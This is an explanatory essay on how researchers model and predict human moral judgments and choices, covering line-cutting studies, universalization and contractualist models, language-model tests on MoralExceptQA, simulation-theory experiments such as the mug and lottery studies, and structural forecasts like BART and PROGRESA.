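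Two of the 12 deli cases in Awad and colleagues' study of line-cutting involve someone who cuts in line to ask a series of questions, not to buy lunch. One is a customer asking about a catering order he will pick up next week, and the other is a repair technician asking about the oven. The technician's cutting was among the most acceptable of the 12 cases and the customer's among the least. A rule such as "you may cut if you aren't buying anything" would treat the two cases alike. Across 25 cases at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, the share of people who accepted the cutting varied gradually instead of splitting into allowed and forbidden cases.

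### Four ways to judge a quick question

One way to judge an exception is to start from the purpose of the rule. In *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) summarize the purpose of a line as giving the reward to people who have waited. A man who cuts the line to ask about closing time takes no reward, so he doesn't defeat that purpose. Cutting to order a sandwich would defeat it, but if he has already waited and received the wrong sandwich, letting him cut serves the purpose. Their model subtracts the waiting a person has done from the reward he has received. A child who waited a full turn for cookies and found half of them crushed scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model predicts that people will be more willing to let him go back to the front.

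Another way is to add up harms and benefits. If the man's question makes five people wait ten seconds longer and saves him eight minutes, cutting in line saves about seven minutes overall. If his questions take ten minutes, the five people lose 50 minutes in total, and cutting loses more time than it saves.

Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, distinguish this from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it. By that standard it would be wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. But everyone can safely feel free to be a dentist, since few people want to. The number that matters is therefore *n*ᵢ, the number of people who would act if they felt free to. If *U*(*n*) is how well things go when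 *n* people act, the probability that someone judges the action acceptable is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

Here τ determines how strongly the imagined consequences affect the judgment, and β determines which way people lean when there is no difference.

Suppose the cashier can answer three quick questions an hour without slowing the line, but more than six would stop it. Let *U* be 0 if the line keeps moving and −1 if it stops, with τ = 2 and β = −1. If two customers have questions, the model predicts that 73 percent of people will accept the interruption. If ten have questions, the prediction falls to 27 percent, even if nine of them have decided to wait their turn and only one cuts the line. A model based only on actual consequences would make the same prediction in both cases.

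Contractualist models ask what the affected people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest measuring the ideal agreement by the Nash bargaining solution. This is the arrangement *x* with the largest product of everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Suppose asking now is worth 10 dollars to the man and costs the only other customer 2 dollars. If he pays her 3 dollars, he gains 7 and she gains 1, so the product of their gains is 7. If he pays her 6, each gains 4 and the product is 16, the highest possible. Psychologists use the term "virtual bargaining" for imagining such a negotiation instead of holding it.

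People in line rarely pay each other, but they can take turns doing favors. White and colleagues use a result from research on queues, which shows when self-interested people would keep letting those in a hurry go first:

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{c_L}{c_H - c_L} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

*c*_H measures how bad a minute of waiting is for people in a hurry, and *c*_L measures the same for everyone else. The share of people in a hurry is α, and δ is how much people value their next visit relative to this one. Suppose *c*_H is five times *c*_L. If half of all customers are in a hurry, letting them go first works as long as δ is at least 0.5. If only one in 20 is in a hurry, δ must be at least 0.84, because the people who give way now will rarely need the favor themselves.

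Universalization and turn-taking therefore have opposite implications for rare requests. Letting everyone make a rare request does little harm, but the others also gain little from agreeing to it. For a request that nobody has made before, α is close to zero, and the turn-taking arrangement fails unless people are almost perfectly patient. In White and colleagues' model, α never gets that low, because the model treats even the lowest frequency rating as about 5 percent. The man handing in a found wallet would be a good test, since his request is rare in deli lines but many people would probably let him through.

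### Whether people judge this way

Levine and colleagues tested universalization with a story about a lake where 20 vacationers fish. A new hook catches many more fish. It does no damage if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. When none of the others were interested in the hook, 76 percent of participants found John's plan acceptable. Only 44 percent found it acceptable when all of the others were interested but had decided not to use it, although the actual consequences were the same.

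Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that using the hook was wrong. To test this, Levine and colleagues described vacationers who were all interested but committed to traditional fishing. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51 percent of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 93 percent when it would do no harm. The vacationers behaved identically in both versions, so their restraint can't explain the difference.

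People differed widely in their judgments, which these averages don't show. When participants judged six versions with different numbers of interested vacationers, 55 percent accepted all six and 18 percent rejected all six. Only 27 percent changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would start to die out. Levine and colleagues had also excluded half of their 700 recruits because they failed control questions. One question was whether they believed that nobody else would use the hook, but a forecaster can't exclude people who doubt the facts of a case.

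The participants also read exactly what would happen if too many people used the hook, whereas people in a real line have to work out the consequences for themselves. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed people clips of a game in which eight characters line up to fetch water and one leaves the line. For each of 39 maps, the researchers simulated what would happen if all eight ignored the line and took the shortest path to the water around the others. The characters all got water quickly on some maps and blocked each other on others.

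The simulated results correlated at 0.84 with people's own estimates of what would happen, so people seem to imagine the alternative fairly well. The correlation with moral judgments was lower, at 0.65. An equation combining four measures of the actual consequences correlated at 0.84 with the moral judgments, and adding universalization raised this to 0.89. But the researchers fitted both equations to the same 39 maps, so these correlations don't measure how well the equations would predict judgments on new maps. The weight on one measure of harm also changed sign when the researchers removed total welfare, so it is risky to apply the equation to maps where harm and welfare are related differently.

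The evidence for the other accounts has similar limits. White and colleagues asked adults about children lining up for a snack, and their model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with the average judgments it was fitted to. In Awad and colleagues' study, the estimate of what would happen if people could always cut in line for the same reason correlated more strongly with moral judgments than any estimate of actual harm or benefit did. Awad and colleagues reported in 2025 that their model, which links features of a case to such estimates and then to a verdict, predicted judgments better than standard machine learning methods. With so few cases, the model may have the same advantage that theories of risky choice had on small datasets.

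People may also switch between procedures. According to *Resource rational contractualism*, they use shortcuts such as rules when working out a full agreement isn't worth the effort. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* found that a third of its participants were best described as always applying the rule strictly, and another third as always bargaining in their heads. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use. A simulator would therefore have to predict which procedure each person will use, and then carry it out correctly.

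### Taking a language model through the steps

*When to Make Exceptions* turned this research into a test for language models, called MoralExceptQA. It has 148 cases: 66 about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbor's property, and 28 about cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. In the property cases, a stranger tries to get a man called Hank to do the damage by offering him money or threatening his son. The researchers invented the camp's rule against cannonballing and varied its purpose, either to protect children's art from splashes or to keep an art class quiet. When the purpose was to protect the art, only 32 percent of people would allow a cannonball by a girl who was too small to make much noise but still made a big splash.

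The researchers also developed MoralCoT, a series of questions that takes a language model through a simplified version of human reasoning. The model answers questions about the rule's purpose and who gains and loses, then gives a verdict with its earlier answers in the prompt. This raised the F1 score of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, from 53.9 to 64.5. F1 balances missed exceptions against false ones and has a maximum of 100. An extended version of Delphi scored 58.3.

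It was a good result for 2022, but it is doubtful that InstructGPT was reasoning as people do. Almost all the improvement came from the cases about cutting in line, where the score rose from 42.4 to 62.1. In the property cases it rose only from 70.0 to 70.7. When tested separately on the intermediate questions, InstructGPT scored 36.6 on whether an action fits the rule's purpose, lower than the 41.5 for random answers. The questions may have helped mainly by making the model more willing to allow exceptions. Refusing to allow an exception accounted for nearly all its errors without the questions and about two-thirds with them.

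Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, repeated the test with GPT-4, which scored 83.2 without MoralCoT and 67.0 with it. If MoralCoT's steps had worked by making a model think more like a person, they should have helped GPT-4 too, or at least not lowered its score so much.

### Letting an equation decide

Kwon and colleagues then tried neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit rules or equations. GPT-4 reads the case and supplies numbers, such as how much worse off a person would be if he couldn't cut. An equation turns the numbers into a forecast. For the property cases, the equation is

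$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(\text{offer} - \beta \cdot \text{cost})}}$$

The offer is what the stranger would pay Hank, and the cost is what it would take to undo the damage. Here the language model's output is the input to the theory, whereas in the hybrid models of risky choice, a theory's forecast was an input to a learning algorithm.

The table compares these models with GPT-4 alone. The average error is the mean gap between the forecast and the share of people who accepted the exception. A forecast of 50% has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69.

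| Method | F1 | Average error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.2 | 0.29 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 0.37 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates features, regression decides | 83.6 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features, theory decides | 84.3 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| People rate psychologists' features, theory decides | 88.3 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The equations hardly improved the yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-4 alone was slightly more accurate than the theory using its ratings. The published accuracies of the last three methods fit a set of 126 cases, not 148, so one case changes accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Features that GPT-4 selected worked nearly as well as those from psychological research.

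The forecasts of how many people would accept an exception improved much more: the average error fell from 0.29 to about 0.10. But Kwon and colleagues fitted regressions to human answers in these studies and describe no held-out cases, while GPT-4 alone received no human answers. GPT-4 was also very overconfident about cases that divide people. Simply adjusting its answers to fit past human percentages might have removed much of the error, just as a random forest corrected the forecasts of prospect theory without noise.

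The fishing problem gives better evidence that the theory itself helped. GPT-4's own forecasts didn't change with the number of interested vacationers, and its verdicts were right only half the time. When GPT-4 estimated the consequences and the universalization equation made the forecast, every verdict was right and the average error fell from 0.44 to 0.13. The error fell to 0.06 when the equation used people's own estimates of the consequences, because their judgments reflected their mistakes about the situation. People expected things to get worse even before the number of users reached the danger point, whereas GPT-4's estimates matched the story exactly.

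The model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are much more capable, so they may need less help from a theory. MoralExceptQA may no longer be a fair test of whether they do, because its cases and human answers have been online since 2022 and newer models may have learned from them.

### A better theory or a simulated judge

These results favor supplying a better theory over simulating the person who judges. The universalization equation is an outside predictor whose variables suit the problem. It converts an estimate of how well things would go into a probability, without simulating the scene at a lake or in a line. MoralCoT, which looks more like a simulation of human reasoning, improved one model's predictions but worsened those of a better model.

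The simulation in the water game covers the people in line but not the person judging them. A regression then converts its results into a moral judgment. The simulation is still useful for new cases because it can work out what would happen on a map nobody has seen, so nobody has to supply the consequences by hand. *How do People Universalize?* comes closer to simulating the judge by comparing people's judgments with simulations in which the characters vary in how carefully they plan and how much they anticipate each other. If a crude simulation predicted people's judgments better than an accurate one, that would be stronger evidence that the crude simulation resembles what people do in their heads.

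None of these studies fits a model to some rules and tests it on another. Kwon and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each rule in MoralExceptQA, so their equation for waiting in line can't be used to predict judgments about the camp's swimming pool rule. They add that most moral situations have no theory of this kind yet, and that it is unclear how a machine would choose the right one. Researchers could fit a single model to the line and property cases and test it on the camp rule without refitting. The people who judged the camp cases were also new to the rule and had only a sentence or two explaining its purpose.

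## How well simulation itself predicts in unfamiliar cases

People are the obvious simulators to test because they already have the mechanism a machine would have to copy. If simulation works in unfamiliar cases, a person who knows someone else's situation should predict their reaction fairly well, even when the reaction would surprise a psychologist. Since the early 1990s, philosophers and psychologists have tested this by looking for situations where people predict each other badly.

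### The lottery-ticket experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers pick their ticket and assigned tickets to the rest. When she offered to buy the tickets back, the buyers who had picked theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Stich and Nichols described this experiment to undergraduates in 1992, and the students predicted no significant difference between the two groups' prices.

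Stich and Nichols used the result in an argument from cognitive penetrability. In their sense, a capacity is cognitively penetrable if how much people know about a subject affects how well they exercise it. Suppose a student predicts the price by running her own decision-making system. That system contains whatever quirk makes people reluctant to give up a ticket they picked, so the quirk should affect her prediction even if she has never heard of it. If she relies on a stored theory of behavior instead, and the theory leaves out the quirk, she will get the price wrong. Errors about little-known quirks therefore suggest that people predict from a theory.

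Goldman and Harris replied that the students had started from the wrong pretend inputs, and Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism. Langer's buyers knew only how she had treated them, and they had owned their tickets for days. The students heard about both groups at once and made their predictions a minute or two later.

*Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and colleagues, 1996) describes an improved version. Thirty people each got a ticket for a $30 prize; 15 chose theirs from three tickets and 15 were given one. After spending five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, those who had chosen asked for $6.29 on average to sell their tickets back, and those who had been given one asked for $1.60. Other people from the same population then watched a videotape of an actor going through the procedure. The two versions of the tape differed only in the first two minutes,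 when the actor either chose a ticket or was given one.

The observers' predictions of the price averaged $7.82 if they had seen him choose and $9.37 if they hadn't. Without the guesses above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same observers predicted his grammar judgments with 84 percent accuracy, scored against the researchers' judgments, so they had presumably paid attention.

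The experiment depends on the ticket effect being real, and another team failed to reproduce it. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) answered that this didn't matter, because a simulator should predict whatever the participants did. But if the two groups of 15 differed by chance, no method could have predicted the difference, and the observers who expected none were right about people in general.

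In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested Langer's explanation that choosing makes people feel more likely to get the outcome they want. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, they found that it rarely does. They also note that people may be reluctant to sell a ticket they chose even if they don't think it is more likely to win. The price difference could therefore be real, but it isn't a good test of how well simulation predicts.

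### Owners and buyers

The endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it, provides a more dependable test. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and say how much money they would trade it for. Then they gave everyone a mug and a real chance to trade. The students were predicting their own choices a few minutes ahead, so the predictor and the target couldn't have different decision-making systems.

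Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, asked Cornell University students who owned a mug for the lowest price at which they would sell it, and asked buyers for the highest price they would pay for one. Each group then estimated the other group's average price.

| Who predicted | What they predicted | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
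| Carnegie Mellon students | Their own selling price | $3.73 | $5.40 |
| University of Pittsburgh students | Their own selling price | $3.27 | $4.56 |
| Cornell buyers, first study | Owners' selling price | $4.06 | $5.40 |
| Cornell owners, first study | Buyers' highest price | $2.93 | $1.56 |
| Cornell buyers, second study | Owners' selling price | $4.39 | $6.37 |
| Cornell owners, second study | Buyers' highest price | $3.93 | $1.85 |

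The error in self-prediction may be even larger than it appears. Carnegie Mellon students who hadn't made a prediction asked for $6.46, so stating a low figure may have led the others to ask for less later.

Loewenstein and Adler's second experiment measured how much of the effect people foresee. Let *s* be the price at which owners sell, *c* the value people without a mug place on one when they choose between it and money, and *s*′ the selling price people set before they know whether they will get a mug. The prediction bias is

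$$\beta = \frac{s - s'}{s - c}$$

A bias of 0 means people foresee the whole effect of ownership, and a bias of 1 means they foresee none of it. At Northwestern University, people with a 50 percent chance of winning a mug set a selling price of $4.16, knowing it would apply if they won. Owners wanted $5.96 to sell, and choosers valued the mug at $4.05, so the bias was (5.96 − 4.16)/(5.96 − 4.05), or 0.94.

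Misjudging owners can cost money. In another Cornell study, students had $10 to buy a mug on someone else's behalf and could keep the change. They offered $4.92 on average, but owners wanted $6.83 and accepted only 19 percent of the offers. The students earned 75 cents on average, but would have earned $2.15 if they had all offered $6.50.

### A missing theory or missing inputs

People may make these errors because they predict from a theory that contains too little about ownership. In that case, neither their errors nor their everyday successes are evidence for or against simulation. Or they may simulate, but imagining that they own a mug fails to reproduce the state of owning one.

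Several of Van Boven and colleagues' results favor the second explanation. Students who valued the mug more themselves also expected the other group to value it more, as they would if they were consulting their own reactions. One class had learned about the endowment effect in lectures that used a mug experiment as the example, but its predictions were no better. This counts somewhat against the theory explanation, because new information about a subject should improve a theory of it, though the researchers didn't test what the students remembered. A $2 reward for accuracy didn't improve predictions either.

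The best evidence comes from the last of their five studies, in which all 54 students acted as buyers for someone else. The researchers gave about half of them a mug to keep. These students imagined that they would sell a mug for $5.91, compared with $5.06 for the rest, and they offered $6.24 instead of $5.36. Owning a mug therefore raised offers, which imagining the owner's position had not done in an earlier study. The offers were still below the $7 or so that owners in the earlier studies had wanted. The students with mugs also predicted a slightly higher price from the owner they faced, $5.35 instead of $4.90, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

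Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, suggests that people generally overestimate what others will pay. This could be an alternative explanation for the original finding that owners guessed too high about buyers. It doesn't obviously explain why buyers guessed too low about owners, or why a free mug raised their offers.

### Thirst, embarrassment and obedience

Bodily states and emotions are even harder to imagine than ownership. Loewenstein calls the resulting errors empathy gaps. For example, people who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist food when they are hungry again. Empathy gaps can also affect judgments about other people. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which visitors to a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57 percent thought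 that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88 percent of visitors who had just exercised.

The researchers didn't survey real lost hikers, so the study doesn't show which group was right, though they can't both have been right. The visitors' predictions about the hikers followed their predictions about themselves, and their own thirst had no separate effect once the researchers controlled for these self-predictions. This is consistent with people first asking how they would react and then applying the answer to others. The study doesn't show how they reach that first answer, which could itself come from a theory.

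Van Boven and colleagues argue that emotions change what people notice, how they interpret it and what they feel inclined to do. A calm person who imagines being afraid may get the facts of the situation right and still attend to the wrong ones. Her sense of understanding someone is also unreliable. In another study they cite, new mothers reported understanding other new mothers better than pregnant women did, but were no more accurate about what those mothers were thinking.

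The most famous misprediction concerns obedience. The psychologist Stanley Milgram reported in 1963 that 26 of 40 participants had obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When he described the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students, the most pessimistic expected only 3 in 100 participants to go that far.

The students who predicted how others would behave in Milgram's obedience experiment had only a description of it, with no experimenter insisting that they continue. Van Boven and colleagues list obedience among the behaviors that fear of embarrassment contributes to. In their own experiments, people who didn't actually face having to perform overestimated how willing others would be to dance in front of an audience for $5. Milgram's students may have made a similar mistake, but his result alone can't show whether they simulated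 the situation poorly or relied on a theory that underestimates authority.

### Chocolates on the wrong shelf

Josef Perner, a developmental psychologist, thought he and Deborrah Howes had found an error that wrong inputs couldn't explain. *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (Perner, 1994) describes their task. John puts chocolates on the top shelf and leaves, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf. Children then have to say where John thinks the chocolates are, and what he would say if someone asked him whether he knows where they are.

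A child who imagines being John should answer both questions easily. John thinks the chocolates are on the top shelf, so he would say that he knows where they are. Five- and six-year-olds answered the first question correctly but tended to get the second wrong. In a follow-up with 30 slightly younger children, 70 percent answered the first correctly and only 33 percent the second. Thirteen children got only the first right, while two got only the second right. The correct first answers suggest that many children had the right inputs for the second question.

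Gordon replied that the children's own knowledge might affect the simulation, so that they make John doubtful because they know he is mistaken. Perner answered that young children generally worry less about uncertainty than older ones. He argued instead that imagining chocolates on a shelf doesn't determine whether the imagined person knows they are there, believes it or is just pretending. In his view, the child has to settle that before simulating, which takes some theory. Children aren't the best simulators, though, so their difficulty is weak evidence about what an adult could do.

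### Which replies are testable

Heal objected to the argument from cognitive penetrability. She agreed that ignorance of a quirk shouldn't spoil a properly set up simulation, but thought that false beliefs could. They might supply the wrong inputs, change the predictor's reasoning by making her angry, or lead her to distrust her answer. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) accepted this and conceded that penetrability isn't decisive. But neither they nor Heal thought that such beliefs explained the errors about tickets and mugs.

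Heal's explanation was that simulation works only when one thought leads to another rationally, or at least intelligibly. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so she saw no intelligible reason for owners to want it more, and no reason to expect a simulator to predict that they would. She didn't require perfect logic, since people in a hurry reasonably use shortcuts.

Stich and Nichols tested this restriction against two cases. In the first, two travelers reach the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his left five minutes ago. When people were asked who would be more upset, 96 percent chose the second traveler. That answer is probably right, although both men have lost the same thing and neither could have done anything about it.

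In the second case, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first cannot be more probable than the second. Informal experiments by Stich and Nichols suggested that observers predict this mistake well. Stich and Nichols saw no reason to treat the reactions in these two cases as rational enough to simulate and the mug owners' reaction as too irrational, except that people can predict the first two.

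Their objection is a good one. Unless Heal or someone else specifies in advance which links between thoughts count as intelligible, a defender can count every successful prediction as inside the restriction and every failure as outside it. No test could then refute premise 3 of the argument, that a simulator handles new inputs with the same process that handled the old ones. The restriction would also be little help in predicting reactions to a new dilemma, because a forecaster wouldn't know whether those reactions would be intelligible until she had seen them.

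The wrong-inputs reply can be tested only if simulation theorists name the missing input, as Stich and Nichols had asked them to. Van Boven and colleagues named ownership and tested it by handing out mugs. If owning a mug had not changed the offers, it would have been much harder to blame the errors on a failure to imagine ownership.

Stich and Nichols proposed dropping rationality from Heal's account. In their version, real beliefs and desires may set off some mental mechanisms that pretend ones can't, and only experiments can determine which. They admitted that this version doesn't predict errors in advance either, but suggested tests. If people predict decisions with the same mechanism they use to make them, brain damage that distorts a patient's decisions should similarly distort her predictions of other people's decisions.

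Stich and Nichols also complained that "simulation" had come to cover several different processes. A person who wants to know how an optical illusion will look to a friend can look at it herself. They call this actual-situation simulation, and nobody disputes that it works. Off-line simulation, which runs on pretend beliefs and desires, is controversial. A third process is assuming that other people share one's beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise, and this assumption can be part of a theory.

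The distinction between being in the target's situation and only imagining it explains much of the evidence. In the grammar case, predictor and target read the same sentences. Giving buyers a mug put them closer to the owners' actual situation, and their offers improved. But the argument about extrapolation depends on imagined simulation, the controversial kind, because nobody can put herself in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

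### Where imagination succeeds

People can also be quite good at pretending not to know something. Mazor et al. showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as real players and, like them, took longer over uncertain decisions. Other people couldn't tell the two groups apart, but researchers could distinguish them statistically because the pretenders overacted slightly.

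This is a success with counterfactual inputs, since the players had to imagine lacking information they had, although their overacting led the researchers to describe the simulation as schematic. The players may have run their ordinary decision-making process without the solution, or they may have acted on what they knew about how people play. Either way, it is probably easier to imagine lacking a piece of information about a simple game than to imagine being thirsty when you aren't.

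### People against models

An outside predictor could have beaten the students in the second Cornell mug study by repeating the averages from the first. She would have missed the owners' price by $0.97 and the buyers' by $0.29, while the students missed by $1.98 and $2.08. She wouldn't have had to imagine anything, but she would have needed data from similar students pricing the same kind of mug.

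Her advantage disappears if she applies the pattern to a different procedure. In the first Cornell study, owners wanted about 3.5 times what buyers would pay. If she multiplies the Northwestern choosers' $4.05 by that ratio, she predicts a selling price of about $14. The actual price was $5.96, and people who set a selling price before the coin toss chose $4.16. The ratio compares owners with buyers, and choosing between a mug and money is different from paying for a mug.

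People who learn from feedback can end up with a similarly narrow rule. Van Boven and colleagues report that buyers who learned an owner's price after each of five rounds raised their offers almost to the owners' level. When trading switched to a different object, the offers fell back to where they had started. The buyers had learned what owners wanted for one object, but not much about how owning something affects the price people ask for it.

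In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a range of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, and its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. So an outside predictor can match human forecasters on experiments that are new to it.

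However, these forecasts concerned average effects in surveys, which people usually answer calmly. They don't show whether GPT-4 would predict thirst, obedience, or a particular person's behavior better than people would.

### What an artificial simulator would need

The students who predicted their own selling prices had exactly the right mechanism and still got the prices wrong. An artificial simulator that copied human decision-making perfectly could fail in the same way if its inputs left out the person's bodily state, what she was attending to or what she stood to lose, as written descriptions of situations often do. CORE, for example, builds in principles of human memory, but a transcript of an experiment doesn't normally record whether the participant was hungry.

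A machine might have one advantage over a person, who can't make herself thirsty at will. If developers knew which variable in the simulator corresponded to thirst, they could set it directly. But someone would first have to predict how thirsty people would be in a situation nobody has faced. That prediction may require a theory or data from similar situations, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

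Developers could test a simulator's inputs as the mug experiment did. For instance, they could decide in advance that the simulator needs hunger as an input, measure hunger in a real deli line, and check whether adding it improves forecasts of who will object to the man with the wallet. If it doesn't, they would have to look for another missing input or question whether the simulator's mechanism matches the human one.

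## Predicting what people would do or judge under conditions that have not occurred

Suppose a deli owner records 200 occasions on which someone cuts in line. She notes whether the person apologized and whether the next customer accepted the cutting. Half of the people who cut have a quick question, and half want to order lunch. Customers care only about the delay, so they accept 90 percent of the quick questions and 20 percent of the orders, with or without an apology. But people with a quick question apologize much more often.

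| | Quick questions accepted | Orders accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologized | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 of 100 |
| Didn't apologize | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 34 of 100 |

A predictor that receives only whether the person apologized will forecast 76 percent acceptance with an apology and 34 percent without one. If people keep behaving as before, both forecasts will be exactly right next month too, so a held-out test would not reveal a problem. Suppose the owner then puts up a sign telling everyone who cuts in line to apologize. The predictor forecasts that acceptance will rise from 55 percent to 76 percent. It stays at 55 percent because the apologies did not make anyone more tolerant and were just more common when the delay was short.

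The predictor was right about what to expect after observing an apology, but the sign was an intervention that changed whether people apologized and nothing else. Another 20,000 records of the same kind wouldn't help. The owner could give the predictor the length of each delay, if she realized that it mattered. Or she could randomly choose half of the people who cut, ask them to apologize, and compare the reactions.

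### When a new policy changes how people respond

Knowing the delay may not be enough either, because the 90 percent acceptance rate depended partly on the old rule, which kept such interruptions rare. If the owner announces that quick questions can always go first, more people will come to the front with them, and a customer who happily accepted one interruption may object to the fifth.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas agreed that the statistical models economists used to compare government policies were good at short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy. People decide what to do partly by what they expect, and a new policy can change their expectations. The relations that economists fitted under the old policy may then no longer hold. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

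One of his examples is consumer spending. In the theory he used, people spend a fraction *k* of their permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much as everything they expect to earn. They estimate it from their recent income. An extra dollar this year then raises this year's spending by

$$k(1-\beta) + k\beta(1-\lambda)$$

Here β is how much people value next year's income relative to this year's, and λ is close to 1 if changes in income are usually temporary and close to 0 if they usually last.

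Suppose *k* is 0.9, β is 0.95 and λ has been 0.4. People then spend about 56 cents of each extra dollar in the same year, and an economist who measures this will predict the same effect from a tax rebate. But if everyone knows the rebate will happen only once, λ is effectively 1 for that money, and they spend 4.5 cents. The 56 cents depended on people's preferences, *k* and β, and also on an expectation, λ, that doesn't apply to the rebate.

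Lucas acknowledged that others had anticipated his criticisms, including the economist Jacob Marschak, who argued in 1953 that forecasters need to know the underlying structure of behavior if a policy will depart from past experience. Economists now call a model structural if it is meant to estimate parameters, such as *k* and β, that should stay fixed when policy changes. The generalization criterion relies on the same assumption when it carries parameters from one experiment to another. Calling a parameter a preference doesn't guarantee that it will stay fixed, but researchers have been able to check whether it does in a few cases.

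### A new railway

Before BART opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, Daniel McFadden surveyed people about how they traveled to work. His model gave each way of traveling a value *V*, based on things like its cost, the waiting time and the walk to the stop. The probability of choosing option *j* was

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

Nobody in the survey had taken BART, but everyone had experience with fares, waiting and walking. McFadden could therefore describe a BART trip in those terms and calculate its value using weights fitted to car and bus trips. His team interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running, and he reported the results in Access Magazine (2002).

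| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 percent. It was loosely based on a gravity model, which estimates travel between two areas from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden thought enthusiasm for BART had also raised the forecast. For both reasons, it was a fairly weak benchmark.

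McFadden also wrote in Access Magazine that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The second error may have come from the formula, which assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of travelers from each existing one. If 80 percent of people drive and 20 percent take the bus, a train as attractive as the bus would take a sixth of each group. But a train would probably attract a larger share of the bus passengers than of the drivers.

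McFadden thought his model's forecasts are often approximately right even though people don't consciously maximize their self-interest, as the model assumes. He thought this was because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their interests. If so, a forecaster can predict how people will respond to a new option without reproducing how they choose.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

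In 1998, a Mexican program called PROGRESA began paying poor families in 320 randomly chosen villages if their children attended school. Families in 186 other villages received nothing, so researchers could measure the program's effect. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin tried to predict that effect using only data from families who had not yet received a subsidy. They later published the work as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

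Todd and Wolpin used children's wages to predict how families would respond to a school subsidy. Nobody in their data had ever been paid to attend school, so there was no simple statistical method to compare with theirs. If a child could earn 300 pesos, sending her to school costs the family 300 pesos in lost income. A subsidy of 100 pesos reduces that cost to 200, much as if she could earn only 200, except that the family is 100 pesos richer. Wages varied with a child's age and sex and with the distance to the nearest city, so the data contained information about how families respond to this cost.

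The model predicted 74.9 percent attendance for girls aged 12 to 15 in the subsidized villages, and actual attendance was 74.4 percent. Based on the situation in those villages the year before, it estimated the subsidy's effect at 10.1 percentage points. The trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the comparison.

The forecast for boys was almost as close, at 77.1 percent against 76.3 percent, but probably because two errors canceled out. The model predicted about the same effect for boys as for girls, while the trial found smaller effects for boys, most of which were indistinguishable from zero. The model also tended to predict slightly too little attendance without the subsidy. The model did worst for children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade. Its attendance forecasts for them were too high by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 points for boys, although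 the trial measured the effect on these children imprecisely.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare programs that Mexico had not tried. They estimated that paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments but the same total cost, would increase the gain in schooling by about 25 percent. The trial can't confirm this estimate because every subsidized village had the same payment schedule.

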